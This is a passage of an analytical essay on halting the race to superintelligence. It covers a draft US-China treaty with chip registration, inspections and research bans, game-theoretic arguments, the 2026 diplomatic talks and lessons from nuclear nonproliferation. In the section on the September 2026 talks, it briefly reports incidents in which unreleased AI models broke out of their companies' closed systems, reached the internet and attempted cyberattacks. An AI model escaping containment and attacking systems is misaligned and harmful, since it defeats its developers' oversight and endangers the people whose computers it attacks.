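The treaty would also require each member, within 120 days, to put every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into declared facilities that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s would take a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. They cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Inspectors would follow every new AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and the two leading powers could cap how many the world makes each year.

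Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under the draft treaty the world would lose the benefits of better AI, AI companies and financial markets would suffer, inspections might expose secrets, and the United States would give up its lead. They think a race to superintelligence would be worse.

### Non-members and enforcement

A halt by the United States alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If both countries stopped but others did not, Scher and colleagues think the next contender would catch up in perhaps two years. The treaty therefore gives all other countries a reason to join. Members would refuse to sell non-members AI chips or the machines that make them. Non-members could still rent computing power in member countries, where inspectors could monitor its use. Joining would give a country access to chips, much as the NPT offers its members help with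 civilian nuclear technology.

Taiwan is a special problem because of its chip factories and disputed status. The draft suggests copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement. Taiwan isn't a party to the NPT but says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it lets the IAEA inspect its reactors.

If one member suspected another of cheating, it would first ask for an explanation, due within five days. It could then turn to sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans or the UN Security Council. As a last resort it could take "protective actions", which include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. It would have to publish its reasons and stop once the threat was over, and other members would promise not to retaliate.

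A country could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and others could still attack it if it then tried to build superintelligence. These terms are much harsher than the NPT's, which let North Korea leave with everything it had built. The researchers also mention a stronger safeguard, a built-in switch that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chips, though neither country's generals are likely to welcome it.

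These rules might work against a small country, but they are much weaker against the United States and China, which would be the first members of the treaty's Executive Council. The council makes decisions by consensus, so either could block an inspection of a suspected site on its own territory, or a finding that it had cheated. Neither the chemical weapons treaty nor the Baruch Plan gave a suspect this kind of veto. The draft compensates by letting members act on their own evidence without the council's approval. Enforcement between the two strongest members would therefore depend on the same threat of sabotage that MAIM relies on, though they would have much better information about when to use it.

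### Finding the chips

The draft estimates how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the main training limit, how hard they would be to find, and how soon the authorities could register them after the treaty took effect.

| Cluster size, in H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | How hard to find | Registered by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easy | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably easy | Day 1 |
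| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear | Day 10 |
| 100 | 4 months | Probably hard | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Hard | Second year |

Governments could find the largest clusters with methods they already have. A data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much electricity as a small city, and satellites can detect its power lines, substations and waste heat. For smaller clusters, investigators would need sales records, interviews with technicians, and informers. Smuggled chips are harder to trace this way. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and a government planning a secret project could start with those.

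By these estimates, a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips, costing about $30 million at 2025 prices, could exceed the main limit in less than two weeks, and it is unclear whether anyone would find it. A run of that length using 2025 methods would produce a model somewhat weaker than DeepSeek's V3, which would pose little threat to humanity. The danger would come from a much longer run or better methods.

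### Checking what the chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to tell forbidden training from permitted use. Training usually requires chips to exchange data much faster than running a finished model does, so inspectors could require slow connections between chips. They could also install cameras, measure power use, and repeat a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. The IAEA already runs more than 1,400 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites, so continuous monitoring has a precedent.

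All of this requires people on site. In theory a chip could report its own activity or block forbidden work, but current chips are not secure enough to stop a government from tampering with them. Citing a 2024 study, the draft estimates that secure versions would take two to five years to develop, and it reports no known significant progress since that study. Until such chips exist, owners would have to switch off any chips that inspectors could not check by other means.

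Military and intelligence data centres are even harder to monitor. The draft would give foreign inspectors less access to them and rely more on automated checks. Few governments would sign otherwise, but these sites would also be an obvious place to hide a project.

Checking compliance also becomes harder as models improve. The treaty assumes that existing models are safe to use, so inspectors only need to check that nobody is training a new one. If an existing model could do much of the work of AI research, inspectors would also have to monitor what people asked it to do. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought current models were not obviously capable of that, but warned that every delay would make monitoring harder and perhaps impossible.

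### Why research is harder to monitor

The limit on training would lose its effect if researchers kept finding ways to do more with less computing power. The draft cites an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about a twenty-seventh as many in three years. Sixteen unmonitored chips could then train it in four weeks instead of two years.

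A single discovery can also save years of work. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven. The treaty would therefore ban research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, into training across many scattered sites, and into better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, would remain legal.

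The proposed checks concentrate on researchers because a few people with ordinary computers can develop a new training method, and their work wouldn't show up on satellite images as a data centre does. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only a few hundred are essential. American and Chinese officials could interview these staff, track their jobs and place auditors in organisations where banned work might be happening. Whistleblowers would get legal protection and asylum abroad. Inspectors would also compare the methods used in medium-sized training runs with an approved list, since an unfamiliar technique would suggest banned research.

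These checks would probably expose a large programme eventually, but not necessarily soon. Even the huge Soviet biological weapons programme stayed mostly secret until a defector described it. Many people beyond a few thousand employees could also contribute. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have basic training in the subject. The draft concedes that a small group working on a completely different approach to AI could be very hard to find. If AI systems can do the research themselves, watching human researchers will reveal even less.

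### The argument from shared danger

A superintelligence that nobody could control would endanger everyone, including the country that built it, whereas a nuclear weapon mainly threatens its owner's enemies. Scher and colleagues argue that governments would accept a treaty out of self-interest once they understood this, and that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction should persuade them. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

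Martin and Kelly (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*. They argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China.

A small game with invented numbers shows when this is true. Two states each decide whether to race or hold back. A state that races alone gains 100 and its rival loses 100. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. Whether one state races or both do, there is a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe that harms both equally and leaves no winner. The table gives the average result for one state.

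| This state | Its rival | Catastrophe costs 500 | Catastrophe costs 2,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Holds back | Holds back | 0 | 0 |
| Races | Holds back | +40 | −110 |
| Holds back | Races | −140 | −290 |
| Races | Races | −50 | −200 |

If the loss from a catastrophe is 500, each state does better to race whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had both held back. Critics of a ban describe this situation. If the loss is 2,000, a state does better to hold back as long as its rival does too. But if the rival races, the state does better to race as well, because holding back would not prevent the catastrophe.

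The state's choice then depends on how much it trusts its rival to hold back. With the loss from a catastrophe set at 2,000 and the chance of one at 10 percent, the state should hold back if it thinks the rival is at least 45 percent likely to do the same. If it puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent, it has to be 95 percent sure. So the less a government fears superintelligence, the better the verification it needs before it will agree to stop.

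### Governments that doubt the danger or fear a secret rival

Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. They expect this to change as leaders learn more, but experts still disagree about the danger. A government might also accept that superintelligence is dangerous but trust its own scientists to build it safely. It would then worry mainly about a less careful rival building it first.

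Some American writers think China would use a treaty to get ahead. In an article for the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that the Chinese government favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat. They write that American companies would more or less obey the rules, while the Communist Party would make sure that its own people did not.

States have secretly broken arms treaties before, most clearly with the Soviet biological weapons programme, though the treaty it violated had no inspectors. Whether China would do the same here depends partly on what its leaders believe. They would gain little by secretly building a superintelligence if they thought it was likely to escape their control, but if they thought the danger was exaggerated, they could sign the treaty, let the United States stop, and carry on. American and Chinese leaders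 can't easily tell which of these the other side believes. According to the draft, leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

### The talks of 2026

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Former American officials argued that the United States would also learn about China's progress and weaknesses from the talks.

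The subject had become more pressing by September. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes several incidents in which unreleased models broke out of the closed systems where AI companies were running them, reached the internet and attempted cyberattacks. That month Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI made similar calls. Their companies are competing to build the most advanced AI, and none can be sure that its competitors would stop if it did.

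American politicians were less willing. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, said a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, wanted the companies to be accountable for what they built but said it was important to stay ahead of China. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who thought both American camps wanted to contain China. The newspaper usually takes this view of American policy, but Americans who promise that a slowdown would preserve their lead make it easier to believe.

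Xi's visit to Washington in late September was the first chance to discuss a slowdown in AI development at the highest level. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to use their AI talks to consider slowing the most advanced work. According to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), fear of a catastrophe had put AI at the top of the summit's agenda.

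The leaders agreed on something much smaller. On 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general, and is Trump's preferred term for it. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese government called the talks an "AI Dialogue" in its announcement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The two countries also agreed to speed up their work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

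The incident channel could be useful if, for example, an American model escaped and attacked Chinese computers. The United States could use the channel to explain that it had not ordered the attack, though China might not believe it.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than a 2024 understanding between the two countries, which covered only AI's control over nuclear weapons. But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how it would work. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders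 Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders also talked about superintelligence without going into what it meant.

None of these agreements limits the development of AI. Both countries remain free to train models and build data centres of any size, and neither has accepted inspections. Bessent said that competition with China would not affect the military understanding, and that American companies still needed to keep their technological lead.

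The agreements resemble the early steps in the draft treaty. Scher and colleagues imagine the United States and China starting with a joint declaration against certain uses of AI, then opening secure channels and telling each other about large training runs in advance. They would negotiate limits only after that. So far the two countries have taken the steps that require them to give up the least. Advance notice of training runs would be a better test of whether they want to go further.

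### Bargaining for a slowdown

Goldstein and Salib, who published their proposal shortly after the Washington summit, think China will never accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten to "throttle" China's AI development, and to give up throttling in exchange for a slowdown by both countries.

The proposal would use chip controls, the obvious source of leverage over China, as sanctions on Iran were used before the 2015 deal. It would also address the weakness of a purely voluntary slowdown, which is that China could catch up once American companies stopped.

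China would have to fear the threat and believe the promise, and both are doubtful. It has been reluctant to import even the H200s it was allowed to buy, so losing access to such chips may not worry it much. Losing rented access to better chips might. China could also respond to new controls with its own controls on rare earths. Because the United States withdrew from the Iran deal, Chinese leaders might want the controls lifted before they slowed AI development, and the United States would then lose its leverage early.

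The terms would also have to look fair to China. The draft treaty sets the same training limit for both countries, which removes the American lead in new models. But American data centres have far more computing power, and the treaty would ban research into better chips and let either country block sales of chipmaking machines. China might therefore stay behind in hardware while the treaty lasted. This gap would matter less if nobody could train more powerful models, but computing power is also needed to run existing ones, and the country with more chips would have a head start if the treaty collapsed.

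Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they will probably have to settle the future of their tariff truce. They could also discuss chips in conjunction with limits on AI, but Bessent mentioned no offer from either side to do so in his account of the Shenzhen meeting.

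## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the main historical cases with the American chip controls. Its entries are rough judgements. The benefit is what the government expected to gain, judged as far as possible from what it said and spent before the outcome.

| Case | Perceived benefit | Outside leverage | Chokepoint | Chance of detection | Assurance offered | Stage when pressure came | Outcome |
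| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| West Germany, 1954–69 | High | Very high | Little used | High | American protection | Before any programme | Never started |
| Soviet Union, 1945–49 | Very high | Low | Weak | Low | American disarmament, later | Under way | Built the bomb |
| China, 1955–64 | Very high | Low | Soviet help, until 1960 | Medium | None | Under way | Slowed, then built it |
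| South Korea, 1974–76 | High | Very high | French plant | High | American protection | Before it had a plant | Stopped |
| Taiwan, 1976–88 | High | High | Reprocessing equipment | Medium, later high | American protection, weaker after 1979 | Before it had bomb material | Stopped, after breaking promises |
| Pakistan, 1972–98 | Very high | Medium, often unused | French plant, but not centrifuges | High | Aid, on and off | Under way | Slowed, then built it |
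| North Korea, 1993–2006 | Very high | Low, except for China's | Weak | High for plutonium, low for uranium | Reactors, oil and better relations | Under way | Slowed, then built it |
| Libya, 1997–2003 | Medium | High | Smuggled parts | High by 2003 | Sanctions relief, informal promises | Under way, with little progress | Stopped |
| Iraq, 1981–2003 | High | Very high after 1991 | Foreign equipment | Low, then high | None it could trust | Under way | Stopped, after losing a war |
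| Iran, 2002–26 | High | Medium | Weak | High until 2025 | The 2015 deal, until 2018 | Under way | Slowed, and short of a weapon so far |
| Soviet biological weapons, 1971–92 | Low | Low | None | Low | A treaty without inspectors | Long under way | Not deterred |
| Chemical weapons ban, 1993–2023 | Low to medium | Trade limits | Listed chemicals | High for large plants | Equal rules and inspections | After stockpiles existed | Stopped, in most member states |
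| Syrian chemical weapons, 2013–24 | High | High in 2013, then low | Listed chemicals, but not chlorine | Medium | No American strikes | After a stockpile existed | Partly stopped |
| Chip controls on China, since 2022 | High | Medium | Advanced chips | Medium | None | Under way | Slowed |

All four countries in the table that built nuclear weapons thought the bomb was worth great sacrifices. This supports critics of a ban, but perceived benefit does not explain every case. Park wanted a bomb in case the United States abandoned him, and he gave up the programme when it made abandonment more likely. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme although it had little need for one.

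West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan all depended on a protector and showed restraint, though Taiwan fits this pattern less well because it kept restarting its program. Pakistan does not fit, since it relied on American aid in the 1980s and continued its program, but the United States hardly used its leverage. Iraq stopped its program even though it had no protector.

Pressure worked best before a state could make its own bomb material. Libya fits this pattern because it had not enriched any uranium, although its programme was about six years old. But some governments gave up finished weapons. South Africa dismantled its six bombs. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons left on their soil in exchange for economic and security assistance, as Robichaud recounts in Asterisk. The members of the chemical weapons ban also destroyed large stockpiles. Most of these governments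 no longer faced the enemy they had armed against, or had never fully controlled the weapons.

When outsiders blocked one route to a weapon, the state usually took another. China made its first bomb from uranium instead of plutonium, Pakistan and North Korea turned to centrifuges, and Iraq separated uranium with magnets. South Korea is the exception, but it also risked losing US protection.

Detecting a programme often did not lead other states to stop it. The United States knew about Pakistan's programme for years, and Western governments kept their dispute over Soviet biological weapons mostly private even after a defector had described the programme. In Taiwan, by contrast, an informant helped the Americans end the work.

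Assurance has a mixed record. Iran kept to the limits in the 2015 deal until about a year after the United States withdrew. North Korea cheated on an agreement that offered it large benefits, though the United States was late in meeting its own commitments. Iraq ended its programme without any assurance it could trust, but only after losing a war.

### When inspections endanger the inspected state

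Inspections were central to many of these disputes. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that rivals could often keep the same balance of power at lower cost by agreeing to arm less, yet the world spent $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016. A state can prove its good faith by letting inspectors look wherever they like, but the inspectors may also learn how to attack it. The paper therefore considers the usual explanation for the lack of agreements, that each side fears the other will cheat, incomplete.

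In their model, one state might secretly arm and another monitors it. If we ignore the discounting of future gains, the first state keeps to an agreement when

[s + d(1 − s)]V ≥ sG − k

Here s is the chance that a secret effort produces the weapon in a given period, and d is the chance that the monitoring state detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. V is the most the agreement can offer the first state for complying. G is how much better off the first state would be with the weapon than if the monitoring state caught and punished it, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is what the first state can expect to lose by cheating, since a finished weapon soon becomes known and an unfinished one may be detected. The right side is what it can expect to gain.

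In a hypothetical case where V is 100, G is 500, k is 5 and s is 0.1, the agreement holds as long as the chance of detection is at least 39 percent. If the state can arm faster, raising s to 0.15, the chance has to be at least 65 percent. Suppose that inspections with more than a 50 percent chance of detection would reveal enough about the state's defences to make attacking it worthwhile. An agreement is then possible only if the state arms at the slower rate.

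Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. They find that without it, the two sides could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat, because the first state could open up enough that cheating could not succeed.

Coe and Vaynman test their theory on three periods. In Iraq, the office that hid Saddam's weapons programmes also protected him, and inspectors needed to search some of the palaces where he lived. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Almost every visit that Iraq obstructed involved sites of this kind. Coe and Vaynman conclude that there would have been no war in 2003 without the trade-off between transparency and security. That may go too far, because inspectors had wide access to Iraq, including the palaces, in the months before the invasion.

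Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them. Civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to making bombers, and only inspectors could have checked them. Britain refused inspections partly because they would have shown how far its military stocks had run down, which might have led France to doubt Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

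The third test is the Cold War, when most agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor from outside. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty was an important exception. It eliminated a class of land-based missiles small enough to move at night. American negotiators first demanded inspections at any place and time, then realised their own government could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The final treaty allowed narrower inspections. At one missile factory, a sensor checked whether each departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

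### When military and civilian uses look alike

Vaynman later worked with Tristan Volpe on how the trade-off varies between technologies. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race to superintelligence, summarises their theory. If military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors have to look more closely to detect cheating. If the technology is used throughout the armed forces and the economy, close inspection reveals more secrets unrelated to the agreement. States find it hardest to agree when both are true.

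| | The technology has few uses | The technology is everywhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Military and civilian uses look different** | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: few obstacles to agreement | Warships: agreements that states could monitor from outside |
| **Military and civilian uses look alike** | Nuclear technology: agreements with close inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and modern satellites: almost no agreements |

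Anti-satellite weapons were hard to tell apart from peaceful spacecraft and hard to inspect without exposing secrets. The United States and the Soviet Union tried to limit them three times between 1978 and 1989. But a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and Soviet negotiators wanted the American space shuttle to count as a weapon. Inspections might have settled such questions, but the Americans thought close inspection of their satellites would reveal too much.

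The two theories fit several cases in the table. Soviet leaders had reason to fear inspectors in 1946, and Iran says it fears them now. The 2015 deal gave inspectors good access to Iran's nuclear plants but not to its military bases. Coe and Vaynman think this was about as much access as Iran could safely accept. Biology belongs in the bottom right corner, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors.

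Chemistry is a more awkward case because it is also used throughout the economy, and the same substance can go into a plastic or a shell. Vaynman and Volpe answer that armies left poison gas to specialised units, so an inspector in a plastics factory would learn trade secrets but little about a country's defences. This explanation is reasonable, but they classified the technology knowing that the treaty had succeeded.

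The theories also disagree about long-range missiles. The superpowers failed to agree on a freeze in 1964 but agreed on limits in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit the later agreement to better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe note that military missiles had moved into underground silos while space rockets still stood on open launch pads, which made the two easier to tell apart. Both changes happened in the same years, so it is hard to say which mattered more.

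Neither theory explains Pakistan, where the United States had most of the information it needed but did little with it. Both theories are more about when rivals can agree on limits than about whether anyone will enforce them.

### Where AI falls in the table

The United States and China expect AI to bring economic growth as well as military power, so the perceived benefit is at least as high as in the nuclear cases. Each has some leverage over the other, through chips and rare earths, but no third country could force either to stop. Advanced chips are the chokepoint. Outsiders would probably notice a very large data centre, but not a better algorithm. Neither government has given the other a firm assurance about superintelligence. Pressure would come after both had built large AI industries but before either had superintelligence, which is a later stage than in South Korea's nuclear programme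 and an earlier one than in North Korea's. So far, the only result is that chip controls have slowed China.

### The case that AI is harder to control

The superpowers could press weaker countries to go without the bomb, but with AI the great powers would have to restrain themselves.

Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, identify three more differences. AI has uses throughout the economy, while nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. AI also has no input as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium. And its value rises gradually with its quality, whereas even one crude bomb transforms a country's position. A government would therefore have to restrict something its companies use every day, with no obvious point at which to stop.

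AI also spreads more easily than nuclear weapons technology. A country that wants to help another build a bomb has to move reactors, centrifuges or scientists, and intelligence agencies may notice. A trained AI model is a file, and Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out in *AI and the A-bomb* that once a developer has released one, others can copy it and cheaply remove its safeguards. They also note that companies built 51 notable models in 2023 and governments only two, so a government that signed a treaty would be making promises about work done mostly by companies.

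Verification is also less developed for AI than for nuclear weapons. Nuclear inspectors take physical measurements that experts can check against agreed standards. AI has no equivalent, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Researchers can partly trace how a model reaches its answers, but not well enough to produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept. The Modern War Institute adds that people might take some time to realise that superintelligence had arrived, whereas the Soviet test of 1949 left radioactive debris in the air.

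*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) tries to quantify how difficult cooperation is. It grades each problem from 1 (low) to 4 (extreme) on five points: the number of parties, the harm each can do to the others, the temptation to defect when others do, the collective loss if cooperation fails, and the difficulty of enforcement. The score is ten to the power of the average grade. Advanced AI averages 3.6 and scores 3,981, while nuclear rivalry averages 3.0 and scores 1,000.

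The fourfold gap looks large mainly because of the scale. It also depends on who counts as a party, because the grade for AI includes universities and open-source programmers. If only a few leading developers and their governments counted, that grade might fall from 3 to 1, the same as for nuclear rivalry, and AI would score about 1,585.

### The case that AI is easier to control

*The Manhattan Trap* accepts that states are unlikely to agree on limits for AI in general, but argues that superintelligence is different. A project to build it would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see, so it would be distinguishable from most civilian work. Nobody has superintelligence yet, so no army or industry depends on it. The paper suggests keeping the largest training centres apart from military computers, so that inspectors would see few other secrets. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms,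 this would move superintelligence from the bottom right corner of the table to the top left.

The chip supply is also unusually concentrated. Several countries can enrich uranium, but only ASML makes the machines needed to make the most advanced chips, and a handful of companies train the leading models. Horowitz and Kahn argue that this concentration is temporary and that Chinese companies have a strong incentive to catch up.

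*The Manhattan Trap* also relies on the argument from shared danger. If both governments believe that superintelligence would endanger whoever built it, neither wants to cheat, so the paper infers that verification could be far from perfect and still suffice.

The claim that superintelligence projects are easy to distinguish is weaker than it looks, because AI companies use the same chips to train commercial models, and a general-purpose model may become dangerous simply by getting better. According to the paper itself, training spread over many sites, or much more efficient algorithms, would make control harder. The North Korean and Pakistani programmes survived because they had a second route, and better algorithms could provide one for AI.

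Governments could draw a sharper line by agreement. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests capping computer code at 5 percent of a model's training data and requiring models to score below a set level on tests of AI research. Inspectors could then measure compliance, much as they measure uranium enrichment. But companies would lose one of AI's most profitable uses, so the rule would be expensive for the countries that led in AI. The paper also considers locking away today's best algorithms, which, by its account, would probably delay forbidden research at first but give no lasting assurance.

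### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have pointed to the IAEA as a model for governing AI. Horowitz and Kahn think this wastes effort and would rather build on bodies that set standards for widely available technologies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

Klyman and Piliero would limit what states do with AI more than what they build. They cite the superpowers' agreement on incidents at sea, which restricted dangerous manoeuvres but not ships, and a 2015 pledge by Barack Obama and Xi Jinping not to steal intellectual property through cyberattacks. Such rules need less inspection because others can often observe the behaviour. But a violation becomes visible only after someone has done harm, which would be too late for an AI system that nobody could control.

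The two sides are partly discussing different kinds of AI. Horowitz and Kahn mostly mean the AI that businesses and armies use now, and they accept that superintelligence might give its first owner a lasting advantage. Vermeer (2024) argues in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* that the answer depends on the kind of AI. A governance structure like the one for nuclear technology may suit AI that poses serious risks, takes large resources to acquire and use, and relies on physical assets that others can monitor. AI that poses little risk could have rules more like those for the internet.

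Critics of the analogy can also overstate how easy nuclear technology was to control. Klyman and Piliero say that a hard line separates peaceful from military nuclear work, which is true of a country that buys its reactor fuel abroad but not of one that enriches its own, as Iran did.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works, defends the comparison on more modest grounds. It finds that researchers often use nuclear history to learn what would not work for AI, or to show that governments once took radical ideas such as the Baruch Plan seriously. Neither purpose requires the technologies to be very similar. Robichaud is more hopeful and argues that weak rules can become stronger. Strengthening the nuclear rules took about three decades and several shocks, though, and there may be less time to strengthen rules for AI.

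### How much so few cases can show

The table covers 14 cases and six possible causes. Even if each cause could only be high or low, there would be 64 combinations, and 14 cases can cover at most 14 of them. Someone who looks for patterns in so little data will find some by chance.

The cases are not independent either. The United States applied much of the pressure in most of them, and Khan's network connects Pakistan, North Korea and Libya. Hindsight may also bias the ratings, because it is easy to decide that Stalin wanted the bomb more than Park did once we know that only Stalin got it.

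The selection is also skewed towards famous cases. West Germany is the only country in the table that never started a programme, although several countries outside it explored nuclear weapons and went no further. Many of those decisions caused no crisis for historians to write about. Miller's comparison of many countries is therefore a better guide than the table to how often deterrence succeeds.

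A few cases can still disprove a sweeping claim. If Park thought a bomb was vital, South Korea alone refutes the claim that no state gives up a weapon it considers vital. A single case can also show how something happens, such as how a state switches to a second route when it loses the first.

These cases are not enough to estimate the probability that the United States and China would both hold back from superintelligence. The nearest precedents are agreements between armed great powers, such as the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the INF Treaty. The parties to those agreements kept other powerful weapons, and none had to give up something it believed a rival could use to dominate it.
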